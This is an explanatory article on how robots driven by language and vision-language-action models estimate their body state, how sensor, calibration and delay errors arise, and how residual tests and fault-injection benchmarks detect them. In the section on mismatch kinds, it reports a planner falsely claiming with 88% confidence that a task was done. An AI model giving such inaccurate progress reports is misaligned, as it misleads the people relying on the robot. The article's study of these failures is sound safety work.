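# Body-state estimation errors as a safety failure in robots driven by language models

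## How a robot driven by a language model knows where its body is

Body-state estimation is the branch of robotics that deals with a robot's body state: the angle and speed of each joint, the lean of the trunk, what the hands and feet touch, and the forces on them. No single sensor measures all of this, so software estimates it from instruments that each measure one physical quantity, such as the rotation of a shaft or the current in a motor. Every later decision about motion depends on that estimate. Engineers call this kind of sensing proprioception, a term from physiology for the sense that lets a person touch their nose with their eyes shut.

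A body-state mismatch is a difference between a robot's real body state and the one its software commanded or assumes. Any robot can have one, but putting a language model at the top of the control chain is newer. The model can issue commands that would be sensible if the body were where the software places it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for the general case, in which nothing crashes, the system's apparent confidence stays high, and the robot acts on incorrect information about the world.

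### From "hand me the cup" to a moving arm

Suppose a person says "hand me the cup" to a robot with one arm, a gripper and a camera. Two kinds of model can handle the request.

A language-model planner picks the next step and leaves the motion to other software. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight such models in simulated homes. In each round, a model chose at most one of 42 actions, such as MoveToObject or TakeObject. A vision-language-action (VLA) model instead maps the camera images, the instruction and often the body state directly to robot motions.

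VLA models usually issue motions in short batches called action chunks, and the robot carries out a whole chunk before the model gets a new image. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to test how altered hardware affects such models. In that simulator, OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA model, produces eight motions at a time. The arm carries out 20 motions a second, so the model gets a new image every 0.4 seconds.

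Each motion then goes to the low-level controller, a much faster loop that turns a target into motor torque. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, give a standard form of the rule for one joint:

torque = K × (wanted angle − measured angle) + B × (wanted speed − measured speed) + f

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and K sets the spring's stiffness. The second term damps the motion, and the last, f, compensates for gravity, friction or a load. Both measured values in the rule come from the estimated body state. In one system they describe, a learned model chooses actions 10 times a second, while the position controller beneath it runs 1,000 times a second.

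The motor drive converts the torque command into electrical current, the arm moves, and the sensors register the movement. A program called the state estimator combines their readings into a new estimate, and the loop repeats. Estimation is simple for an arm bolted to a table, because the joint angles and the lengths of the links determine the position of the hand. It is harder for a walking robot, because no joint sensor measures how fast the trunk travels. The estimator predicts the trunk's motion from the last estimate, then corrects the prediction with the available evidence. For example, a foot planted on firm ground has zero speed, so the estimator can calculate the trunk's speed from how the leg joints and the trunk are turning. Another work titled *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that this method is only as reliable as the assumption that the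 foot is stationary. If the foot slips, or the software mistakes a swinging foot for a planted one, the correction makes the estimate less accurate.

### What the sensors measure

Joint encoders convert the rotation of a shaft into a position reading, for instance by reading a patterned disk. The gearbox between the motor and the joint has friction, slack and some give, so an encoder on the motor side can miss errors that one on the joint side would show. An encoder with a finely divided scale can still report the wrong angle, because mounting and calibration errors shift the whole scale. Some cheap mechanisms have no encoder. They use stepper motors, which advance in fixed increments, and the software counts the increments it has requested. An overloaded stepper skips some increments, but the software still counts them.

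An inertial unit combines gyroscopes, which measure how fast the body is turning, with accelerometers. Adding up the gyroscope readings gives an estimate of the robot's orientation that slowly drifts. The accelerometers help correct this drift because, at rest, they detect which way gravity pulls. They cannot detect which way the robot is facing, because turning on the spot does not change the direction of gravity relative to its body.

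Robots need other sensors to measure force. The survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) describes how a six-axis force-torque sensor at the wrist uses the slight deformation of an elastic structure under load to measure forces along three axes and torques about them. The reading includes the weight of the gripper, which software has to subtract. A joint torque sensor measures torque about a single axis. Many popular robots have neither sensor. *Minimalist Compliance Control* (2026) lists the ALOHA arms, the LEAP hand and the Unitree G1 humanoid as examples, and proposes inferring external forces from the motors' electrical signals.

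Almost any electric robot can estimate joint torque from motor current, because the motor drive already measures it, but friction, acceleration, gravity and gearbox losses also affect the current. In a bench test reported in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), with known weights hung on a lever, the typical error was about 0.03 newton-metres for a dedicated joint torque sensor and 0.16 for the estimate from current. The test used one motor under a small, steady load, and torque is harder to estimate in a moving arm.

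Cameras are the only sensors on this list that can show the hand and the cup in one view, which makes them the natural check on all the others. But the hand tends to cover the cup at the moment of contact. Even the full set of sensors does not directly show whether the robot has hold of the cup. The gripper's opening and its motor current give indirect evidence, and Gao and colleagues note that neither confirms a stable grasp.

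The Unitree GO1, a small four-legged robot, supplies the position, speed and estimated torque for 12 joints, inertial readings, and the force on each foot. In the set-up described in *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026), it supplied these data about 50 times a second.

### Three readers of the body state

The estimate has up to three destinations, and each gets it in a different form.

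The low-level controller gets numbers, many times a second, and uses all of them.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model usually receives the state of the robot's body as a vector of numbers. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists the usual contents as joint positions, speeds and torques, the pose (position and orientation) of the hand, and the state of the gripper. In practice, vectors often contain less. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 16 numbers: seven for the hand's pose, seven for the pose of the robot's base, and two for the gripper's fingers. It includes no forces or speeds. Models also differ in where the vector enters. π0.5 turns it into text and appends it to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT converts it into the same internal format as words and images, and GR00T N1 passes it straight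 to the part that generates motion. Nearly all designs supply only the current state, and a single set of positions looks the same whether the arm is passing through a point or stuck there. Three of the nine models that Cui and colleagues tested never read the body state at all.

A planner receives information about the robot's body as text or not at all. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the planner receives one first-person image and text that gives the simulated body's position, orientation and posture, and what it is holding. The input does not include joint angles or contact forces.

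These copies are separate, so an error in one may not appear in the others. Cui and colleagues could show this because their simulator gives the controller the true joint values and the model a separate report. Adding 2 cm of noise to the controller's copy roughly halved OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one set of tasks, but adding the same noise to the model's copy did not reduce it. They also note that a real encoder fault corrupts both copies at once. A test that disturbs only the model's report therefore understates the damage.

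### Five kinds of mismatch

The simplest kind of error is a wrong sensor reading. An encoder whose zero has shifted reports the wrong joint angle, and the error carries into everything computed from that angle.

In wrong execution, the body fails to do as commanded, even though the sensors can be perfectly accurate. A hot shoulder motor may reach a torque limit it did not have when cooler and leave the arm short of its target. The encoder measures where the arm stopped, so the controller's copy of the arm's position is correct. A planner that works from the list of commands it has issued does not have this measurement.

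A calibration error is a mistake in how the software relates the robot's parts to one another. To reach a cup that the camera sees, the software must know how the camera's view lines up with the arm's own coordinates. If that alignment is off by 10 degrees about the vertical axis, a 10 cm reach ends 1.7 cm to the side, even if every joint reading is correct. Cui and colleagues class this as a latent fault, meaning one that changes the robot's motion or its reported state but does not itself alter the camera images. The first image the model receives is therefore identical to the one from a robot without the fault.

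Out-of-date state comes from delay. If the arm in the earlier example bumps into something during the second motion of its eight-motion chunk, the remaining six motions still rely on an observation made before the bump, even though the controller has fresh joint readings throughout. That observation is 0.35 seconds old when the last motion starts.

The fifth kind is a wrong belief about what an action achieved. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the simulated agent dropped a piece of bread it was meant to eat. The model inferred from the empty hand that the eating was finished and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor and the hunger reading had not changed. If the robot then acts as if the task were done, the failure is a false completion. VLA models are prone to it too. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which a model "completes" a task based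 on its body state alone, even though the failure is visible. Planners seem to lack information about whether their last action worked. In *SCOPER* (2026), another test of planners in simulated homes, giving them this information accurately raised success rates by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points.

These kinds of failure are hard to separate in practice. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, and note that this is an outcome, not a cause. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable, or the motion late, and an observer could not easily tell which.

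### A shoulder encoder that is off by 0.025 radians

A mismatch between the measured and true joint angles can stay hidden. Suppose a technician has replaced the shoulder motor and set its zero slightly wrong, so the encoder reads 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) too high. The shoulder should turn to 0.800 radians to reach the cup. The controller applies torque until the encoder reads 0.800. The difference between the wanted and measured angles is then zero, so the spring term vanishes and the arm comes to rest at a true angle of 0.775 radians.

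The hand is 0.8 m from the shoulder's axis, so it has stopped short by

0.8 m × 0.025 = 0.02 m

or 2 cm. With the arm folded and the hand 0.4 m from the axis, the same fault costs 1 cm. The error at the hand changes with posture, so no fixed correction to the hand's position will remove it.

The controller's copy shows a perfectly executed motion. The VLA model's copy agrees, but this isn't evidence that the motion succeeded, because software calculated the hand's position from the same faulty angle. If a planner gets any report, it is that the hand has arrived. Only the camera image shows a gap between the gripper and the cup, and it helps only if a program compares it with the position calculated from the joints. A residual is the difference between a sensor reading and the value predicted by a model of the body, and most classical fault detection consists of monitoring residuals.

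If a stiff arm meets something solid 2 cm before it should, it will push against it. The Shanghai monograph *Physical AI* approximates the force of a slow contact as stiffness times position error. In its example, with a combined stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an error of one millimetre produces about 100 newtons. At a hundredth of that stiffness, a 2 cm error still produces 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag, and during a handover that force may press on somebody's fingers. In a fast collision, the force also depends on the arm's mass and speed.

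### How to score a warning

If a program monitors the robot for body-state estimation errors and raises an alarm, its hit rate is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that do. Lowering the alarm's threshold raises both. Because most runs succeed, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one task in 100 fails, an alarm with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will go off about six times in 100 tasks, and about five of those alarms will be false.

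Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

A language model can also state how confident it is. It is well calibrated if, for example, judgements it states with 90% confidence turn out right 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort judgements into ten bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A model that always states 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 25 percentage points.

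A model's confidence scores can perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, the maximum, and an engineer who knew the pattern could set the robot to stop at 98%. But a person standing next to the robot, told that it is 98% sure it has let go of the cup, would believe it had let go when it was still holding the cup.

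## What estimation theory says about errors and their detection

The Kalman filter is the usual method for combining predictions of the body state with sensor readings. For each quantity, it keeps an estimate and a variance, which is the square of the estimate's typical error. The Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) splits each cycle of the filter into a prediction from the latest command and a correction from the latest reading.

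Suppose a robot hand slides along a straight rail, and one encoder reports its position 100 times a second. Let x be the last estimate of the position, P its variance, u the commanded movement and z the new reading. Q is the variance that imperfect motion adds each cycle, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise.

| Step | Equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the position | x̄ = x + u | 100 + 5 = 105 mm |
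| Predict its variance | P̄ = P + Q | 0.75 + 2.25 = 3 mm² |
| Take the residual | r = z − x̄ | 107 − 105 = 2 mm |
| Find the residual's variance | S = P̄ + R | 3 + 1 = 4 mm² |
| Find the gain | G = P̄ / S | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |
| Correct the position | x = x̄ + G × r | 105 + 0.75 × 2 = 106.5 mm |
| Correct the variance | P = (1 − G) × P̄ | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 mm² |

The gain sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. It is small when the sensor is noisy and large when the motion model is poor. In this example the variance is the same at the end of the cycle as at the start, so the gain stays at 0.75.

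The filter therefore calculates its own uncertainty on every cycle, but the rest of the robot's software might not receive that information. The 16-number state vector that Zhao and colleagues fed to their VLA model contains no variances, so a position accurate to a millimetre looks the same as one accurate to 10 centimetres.

### Testing the residual

If the sensor and the motion model are both sound, the residual averages zero and S gives its variance. The standard test compares the two:

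score = r² / S

*Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) describes the score as the square of the number of standard deviations between the residual and zero. If the noise follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), the score follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. An engineer chooses an acceptable probability of a false alarm and calculates the threshold from this distribution. For a 0.1% probability on each check, the threshold is 10.83.

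In the rail example S is 4 mm², so the residual has a standard deviation of 2 mm. Suppose a knock shifts the encoder by 5 mm. Without noise, the score is 5² / 4 = 6.25, and the test misses the fault. The residual must exceed 6.6 mm to trigger the alarm, and with noise a 5 mm shift does this on about one reading in five. Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation to 1 mm and raises the noise-free score to 25, well over the threshold.

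False alarms limit how sensitive the test can be. At 100 independent checks a second, a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per check produces a false alarm about every ten seconds. Reducing that to one per eight-hour shift requires a threshold of about 26, which means a single residual must exceed 10 mm to trigger an alarm.

A simpler remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) changes a robot's label from healthy to suspect after a run of alarms, and to faulty after a longer run. If the rail robot needed three alarms in a row, independent noise would cause a false alarm about once every four months. A 5 mm offset that stayed in the residual would take 1.3 seconds to detect on average, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 65 cm in that time.

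These probabilities also depend on realistic values for Q and R. If a designer sets Q too high, S grows and a real fault gets a low score. The same multi-robot system stops declaring new faults when the filter's variance passes a set limit, and marks the data as temporarily uninformative. That seems sensible for avoiding false alarms, but it leaves the robot without this check when its estimate is poorest. Some other mechanism then has to slow the robot down.

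### Drift, and an offset in the only sensor

A running filter moves its prediction toward the faulty readings, whereas the averaging calculation held the prediction fixed. After the 5 mm jump, the first correction moves the estimate by 3.75 mm, so the next residual is only 1.25 mm. The two after that are 0.31 and 0.08 mm, as the estimate converges on the faulty position. The average residual over the four readings is 1.7 mm, which scores 2.8.

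A slow drift doesn't produce a large residual even at the start. Suppose the encoder's error grows by 1 mm a second, or 0.01 mm per reading. The residual due to the drift settles at the drift per reading divided by the gain, about 0.013 mm, which on its own would score 0.00004. After 20 seconds the estimate is wrong by 2 cm, as much as the hand was in the earlier example of the mis-set shoulder encoder. A filter with a gain of 0.1 would do little better, because its residual would still be only 0.1 mm.

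*AMZ Driverless* (2019) reports the same weakness in a real driverless racing car, built for the Formula Student competition. The car's filter combined data from six sensors to estimate velocity. The chi-squared test worked "flawlessly" on brief outliers but detected drift only after a long time, when the error was already large. In one failure of the satellite positioning receiver, the test rejected only part of the bad data. The team added a second check that compares all the sensors measuring the same quantity and, if their readings differ too much, discards the one furthest from the rest. This check detected the continuous failure, but it needs more than two sensors for the same quantity.

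An offset in the only sensor is worse still, because it may never produce a residual. Suppose the rail encoder has read 20 mm too high since the robot was switched on. The filter starts from an estimate that is 20 mm too high, adds correct movements to it, and compares the result with readings that are also 20 mm too high. The two errors cancel in the subtraction, so no threshold can detect them. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) distinguishes a score for the residual, which needs only the readings, from a score for the estimate's actual error, which needs the true state. The true state is available only in simulation or from an external measuring system, so a robot at work can calculate only the residual score.

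Some faults leave a residual only during certain motions. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) shows that a fault adds a term to the filter's residual, and that the term's size depends on the system's past inputs. For example, a motor that delivers 10% less torque than commanded leaves no residual while it is idle. Before starting work, a robot could therefore make a short test movement chosen to expose such faults. This movement would not expose the constant encoder offset on the rail, because that error cancels during every movement.

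### What counts as a second source

To detect an offset in its only sensor, a robot needs another measurement that the same fault does not affect, though that measurement need not be accurate. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) describes how a Kalman filter detected a sensor failure on a real test flight by estimating the sensor's reading from other instruments. The estimate often disagreed with both the faulty sensor and a working duplicate, even before the failure. The filter could still detect the failure because the disagreement with the faulty sensor grew significantly only once it had failed. Because this method depends on a change in the disagreement, it could easily miss a joint whose zero a technician set wrongly before the robot was ever switched on. The disagreement would be steady from the start, and software could easily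 treat it as normal.

If two sensors disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one to trust. A third sensor allows a vote. Voting relies on the sensors failing independently, but sensors in the same machine often share a power supply, a mounting or a calibration procedure, or are heated by the same gearbox. When a shared cause like these makes several sensors fail at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

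Suppose each of two encoders has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. If one failure in 20 has a cause that affects both, the chance rises to about 50 in a million. Voting among sensors can also make the estimate worse. If two of three sensors drift together, the average of all three lies closer to the two faulty readings, so a rule that discards the reading furthest from the average discards the correct one.

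Shared errors also cause the filter to overestimate its own accuracy. The racing car's filter, like most, treated noise in different sensors as uncorrelated. Under that assumption, averaging two sensors with a spread of 2 mm each gives an estimate with a spread of 1.4 mm. If both sensors have the same error at every moment, the true spread remains 2 mm, but the filter still calculates 1.4 mm.

To detect obstacles, the same team built two pipelines, one with a laser scanner and one with cameras, that shared no hardware or software. On a robot arm, a camera that locates the hand directly can serve as the second source, as long as its calibration didn't rely on the same faulty encoder.

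### Inferring a push from motor torque

Physics provides one more source of evidence for robot arms. Given the arm's masses and the torque its motors apply, software can calculate how the arm should move. Any other motion implies an outside force or a mistake in the calculation.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, tested ways to detect collisions between a lightweight arm and a person and to react to them. Nine years later, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, compared eight detection methods and judged the momentum observer the best. For a single joint, momentum is inertia times speed. Motor torque, gravity, friction and outside contact are the only things that change it. The observer adds up the known torques over time to predict the momentum, compares this with the momentum calculated from the measured speed,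 and attributes the difference to contact. Its output r, an estimate of the outside torque, obeys

rate of change of r = k × (outside torque − r)

so r climbs towards the true value and covers 63% of the gap in 1/k seconds. The method needs no measurement of acceleration, which is useful because calculating acceleration from encoder readings amplifies their noise. It can also show where the contact is. A push on the forearm loads the joints between the base and the point of contact but not those beyond it, so the last joint with a residual marks the link that was hit.

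Nearly immediate detection of simulated head impacts required k to be at least 500 per second. On the real arms, noise and model errors kept k between 25 and 75 per second, so the residual r took roughly 13 to 40 milliseconds to cover 63% of the gap. To set the alarm threshold, the survey recommends running the arm without contact, recording the largest residual and adding a margin. In one experiment the threshold at the shoulder was 9 newton-metres, equivalent to a push of about 11 newtons at the end of a 0.8 m reach, with no false alarms reported anywhere in the workspace.

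The same experiments show that a fast alarm can do little to reduce the initial impact. When an arm moving at 2 m/s struck a crash-test dummy's head, contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the alarm came about 5 milliseconds after contact began. In another test, a person blocked a moving arm by hand, and the arm took about 200 milliseconds to stop. Such detection can keep an arm from continuing to push or from trapping someone, but limiting the initial impact depends on the arm's speed and mass.

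Filtering can also cause missed detections. Errors in the arm model tend to change slowly, so an engineer can remove them by passing only the fast part of the signal to the alarm. This makes the alarm more sensitive to sharp impacts, but the filter also removes the signal from a gradual squeeze, which changes slowly too. Haddadin and De Luca's survey suggests estimating the slow forces in parallel, with separate settings. To address the conflict between sensitivity and false alarms, *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) adds inertial sensors as a new source of evidence.

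### A wrong payload looks like a push

The observer cannot distinguish an outside force from an error in its model of the arm. Haddadin and colleagues fixed a 2.4 kg mass to an arm without entering it in the controller, and the observer estimated a steady downward force of 23.5 newtons, which is the mass's weight. The demonstration was meant to show how accurately the method measures force, and it did. It also shows that if someone changes a gripper without updating the settings, the observer will treat the difference in weight as an outside force.

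Universal Robots' error page *C158 Collision detected by joint* lists a wrong payload mass or centre of gravity as a possible cause of protective stops. UFACTORY, another maker of robot arms, says that incorrect load settings can falsely trigger its collision detection.

An unrecorded load can make a robot too sensitive to downward pushes, causing needless stops, and, more dangerously, not sensitive enough to upward ones. Suppose an alarm stops the robot when the force at its hand reaches 30 newtons, and an unrecorded 2.4 kg load already accounts for 23.5 newtons downwards. A downward push of only 6.5 newtons will stop the robot, but somebody pushing the hand up, perhaps because it is coming down on them, must exert 53.5 newtons before it stops.

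This matters for robots under a language model because the payload can depend on whether a grasp succeeded. If software enters an object's weight as soon as a planner reports that the hand has it, but the hand is empty, the observer will register an upward push that isn't there. That residual is good evidence of a failed grasp if it is read correctly. A slow, careful estimate can be much finer than the collision alarm. With a 1 kg mass on a stationary arm, Haddadin and colleagues calculated where it rested to within about 0.4 to 1.2 cm. A light cup would probably never set off the alarm, but it might show up in the estimate the alarm is based on.

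Motor faults, like collisions, produce residuals. De Luca's course slides, *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, treat both problems together and distinguish detecting a fault from isolating which one has occurred. A residual at the elbow may come from contact with a person's hand or from a failing motor. Stopping is usually a reasonable first response to either, but a program must identify the cause before resuming the task.

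The observer would not detect the mis-set shoulder encoder either. If the arm's weight exerts at most 12 newton-metres about the shoulder, an error of 0.025 radians changes the predicted gravity torque by at most 0.3 newton-metres, well below the 9 newton-metre threshold. A second source helps detect a fault only if the fault affects it by more than its own noise and model error.

### Robots that walk

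No joint sensor measures how a walking robot's trunk travels, so the estimator relies on the inertial unit. This unit measures acceleration, which software integrates once to get speed and again to get position. Small measurement errors accumulate in both steps. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s², about 1% of gravity, produces a speed error of 1 m/s and a position error of 5 m after ten seconds.

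Foot contacts limit this growth. *Contact-Aided Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering for Robot State Estimation* (Hartley, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2019) credits a breakthrough to Bloesch and colleagues, who in 2012 added the position of every foot on the ground to the quantities the filter estimates. The filter makes a prediction from the inertial unit's measurements, then corrects it using the position of each planted foot relative to the trunk, which is calculated from the leg joints. The method needs no map of the terrain and no model of the robot's masses, so it works for almost any legged machine.

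Bloesch and colleagues proved that such a filter cannot observe the robot's absolute position or its yaw, the direction it faces, because every joint, contact and inertial reading would be the same if the robot had started a metre further east or facing another way. Errors in position and yaw therefore grow without limit until a camera, laser scanner or satellite receiver supplies an outside reference.

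The software may also understate those errors. Legged robots use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. Hartley and colleagues note that this can make the filter treat an unobservable quantity as observable, so its stated uncertainty may shrink without evidence to justify it. A poor starting estimate can even make the filter diverge. Their own design describes errors so that the approximation no longer depends on the estimate, at least in the idealised case. It converged better than the standard filter on Cassie, a two-legged robot, but position and yaw remained unobservable.

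All of this depends on knowing which feet are planted. When a contact sensor detects touch, the filter of Hartley and colleagues treats the foot as stationary and models slipping as random noise that averages zero. A foot that slides steadily in one direction violates that assumption. If it slides backwards at 0.3 m/s, the trunk's forward velocity calculated from the leg joints alone will be 0.3 m/s too high.

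Mistaking a swinging foot for a planted one causes a larger error. Suppose the trunk moves forwards at 0.5 m/s while the foot swings forwards at 1 m/s. Relative to the trunk, the foot moves forwards at 0.5 m/s. If the foot were fixed to the ground, the trunk would have to be moving backwards at that speed, so the contact measurement is wrong by 1 m/s and has the wrong sign. The filter combines this measurement with its inertial prediction, though a residual test may reject it because the disagreement is so sudden. A gentle slip is harder to detect, for the same reason that a slow drift is.

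The balance controller acts on the resulting estimate, so if the estimate wrongly has the trunk falling backwards, the controller may step back or shift weight. That motion disturbs the robot's actual balance and changes the load on its feet, which can cause another slip or another wrong contact decision. Unlike on the rail, where a bad estimate stayed wrong, the response to the error can create new errors within a few control cycles. A humanoid hanging from a hoist is an extreme case because its feet don't touch the ground.

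Robots without foot sensors also have to infer contact, sometimes from the same momentum calculation that arms use. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022), which studied a walking robot with an arm, found it necessary to separate collision forces from the other disturbances in the estimate. An unrecorded load could therefore distort the inferred foot contacts, and those errors could carry into the estimated speed of the trunk.

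### Learned estimators

The mildest of several uses of machine learning is to keep the Kalman filter and have a search program choose its settings. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* describes a search for noise settings that make the normalized error scores follow the chi-squared distribution that theory predicts. The residual test still works as before, but its thresholds are more trustworthy.

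The Shanghai monograph *Physical AI* describes a more radical approach, implicit estimation from observation history, in which a neural network produces the motion directly from recent sensor readings without an explicit estimate. Unlike a single reading, a history can show that a joint is stuck. But the network does not have to produce a predicted reading or a variance, and without them there is no residual to test. Engineers who want to test a residual must train the network to output these values or run a conventional filter alongside it.

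Training a network does not remove the limits on what sensors can reveal. If two body states produce identical readings, the network can only favour the one that was more common in its training data. That guess may be good most of the time but bad after a repair. The payload problem also affects networks that learn an arm's normal motor currents, because a new tool changes which currents are normal.

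### When the estimate is old

An estimate can be perfectly accurate for the moment it describes and still be wrong when the robot uses it. The error is speed times delay:

0.5 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.15 m

A hand moving at a moderate 0.5 m/s is therefore 15 cm from its estimated position if the estimate is 0.3 seconds old. This error is more than seven times the one from the mis-set encoder, and it can occur even when every sensor works correctly. It disappears when the robot stops, so a technician who checks a stationary arm will not find it.

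Delay also interferes with the residual test. The chi-squared test assumes that the residuals average zero. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) gives an example in which a half-second delay and an imperfect model shift that average. Raising the threshold to stop the resulting alarms would hide real faults of the same size.

If each reading has an accurate time stamp, the filter can repeat its prediction step to bring an old state up to date. This removes the whole error if the hand is moving at constant speed. If the hand has instead been braking at 1 m/s² for 0.3 seconds, an error of ½ × 1 × 0.3² = 0.045 m, or 4.5 cm, remains. An unexpected collision is harder to correct for, because the filter predicts that the hand keeps moving through the obstacle.

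Delay lengthens the distance a robot needs to stop as well. Or gives the calculation for a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a safety margin of 0.2 m:

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

The robot needs 0.95 m of clear floor to make the move, and the delay accounts for 0.3 m of that. If only 0.8 m is certain to be clear, the robot should not make the move, however high the confidence of the model that proposed it. Without the delay, it would need 0.65 m and could go ahead.

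## Experiments that inject body faults into vision-language-action models

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers alter a working robot and measure what changes. The main experiments on VLA models use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which one robot arm moves bowls, mugs and other household objects. The best openly available models succeed in 93 to 98% of attempts on an unaltered robot, so it is easy to measure how much a fault lowers the success rate.

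### Eleven changes to one robot arm

LIBERO-RIG, a benchmark by Cui and colleagues, keeps the LIBERO tasks the same and changes only the robot's hardware and set-up, in 11 ways and at five severities. Nine VLA models made 881,500 simulated attempts in total. For the eight models that ran all the tasks, average success fell from 93.2% on the unaltered robot to 91.4% at the mildest severity, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the harshest.

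These figures are less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together and there are only 40 tasks. Cui and colleagues therefore treat each task, rather than each attempt, as the unit of evidence. The resulting 95% confidence interval for the 76.7% figure is 74.2 to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide as it would be if every attempt were independent.

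| Change to the robot | Size at the middle severity | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved around the workspace | 20°, and 1.2 times nearer or farther | 44.8% |
| Scene camera twisted in place | 10° | 59.6% |
| Robot's base shifted | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% |
| Commands rotated about the vertical axis | 10° | 75.2% |
| Camera lens changed | 8° of view | 77.7% |
| Control rate changed | 50 motions a second instead of 20 | 78.6% |
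| Table raised or lowered | 4 cm | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera moved | 4° and 1 cm | 89.0% |
| Commands too strong or too weak | 20% | 90.8% |
| Noise on the hand pose reported to the model | 1 cm and 2° | 93.1% |

The ranking of the faults depends partly on the sizes that Cui and colleagues chose, since there is no obvious way to equate degrees of camera twist with centimetres of table height. At the highest severity, where the rotation of the commands reaches 25°, this latent fault reduced success more than any other fault, to 27.9%.

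A controller that corrected for the rotation could still have done the tasks. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied to each command, and the replays succeeded about as often as on the unaltered robot.

### The same noise in two places

At the middle severity, noise on the reported hand pose did not measurably lower the success rate, which was 93.1% with the noise and 93.2% without it. Cui and colleagues then added the same noise to the controller's own estimate of the body state, testing OpenVLA-OFT on one group of ten tasks with 100 attempts at each noise level.

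| Noise in position | Success with noise only in the model's report | Success with noise in the controller's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 cm | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 2 cm | 96.0% | 47.0% |

Noise in the controller's estimate changes the arm's motion directly, because the controller applies torque to correct errors that don't exist, whereas noise in the report can affect the arm only by changing the model's commands. Noise of 2 cm is so damaging partly because it is large compared with a normal motion. In one chunk that Cui and colleagues replayed, the hand travelled 4.8 cm over eight motions, or about 0.6 cm per motion, which is less than a third of the noise.

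OpenVLA-OFT also made little use of the reported pose. When Cui and colleagues replaced that pose entirely, the model's success rate stayed at 97.0%, the same as on the unaltered robot. They also examined the first motion of each attempt, when the camera images are still identical and any difference must come from the corrupted pose. Even the harshest noise (5 cm and 8°) changed OpenVLA-OFT's first motion by only about 7% of a typical motion's size, probably because the model locates the arm in the camera images.

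This tolerance would help with a software error that affects only the report, but much less with a noisy encoder.

### Why X-VLA is the exception

The harshest noise in the report cut X-VLA's success from 97.6% to 77.7%. No other model lost more than four percentage points.

X-VLA commands absolute hand positions in the robot's own coordinates, while the other models command relative movements, such as "2 cm forward from here". X-VLA bases these positions on the reported pose, so an error in the pose can shift the target.

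The same design protects X-VLA from rotated commands. Averaged over all five severities, it succeeded 96.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% for π0.5 and 67.3% for OpenVLA-OFT. A 10° rotation makes a 10 cm reach end 1.7 cm from its target.

An absolute target stays where it was, so the controller next moves to cover the remaining 1.7 cm. The same rotation misdirects that movement too, but the error left is only 0.3 cm. A relative command has no fixed target, so its error remains until the model corrects it using a new image. Cui and colleagues note that X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and chunk length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of command type.

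X-VLA's advantage might disappear if an encoder is mis-set. Its correction works because the simulated controller measures the remaining distance accurately. If the shoulder encoder had a constant offset, the controller would steer the hand to the wrong place and measure no remaining distance. With no second sensor to check against, it would not detect the error. Relative commands could do better, because a constant offset largely cancels out when the controller measures how far the hand has moved, and the next image would show any remaining gap. LIBERO-RIG does not test this prediction because it adds noise that averages zero rather than a constant offset.

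### Training on altered images

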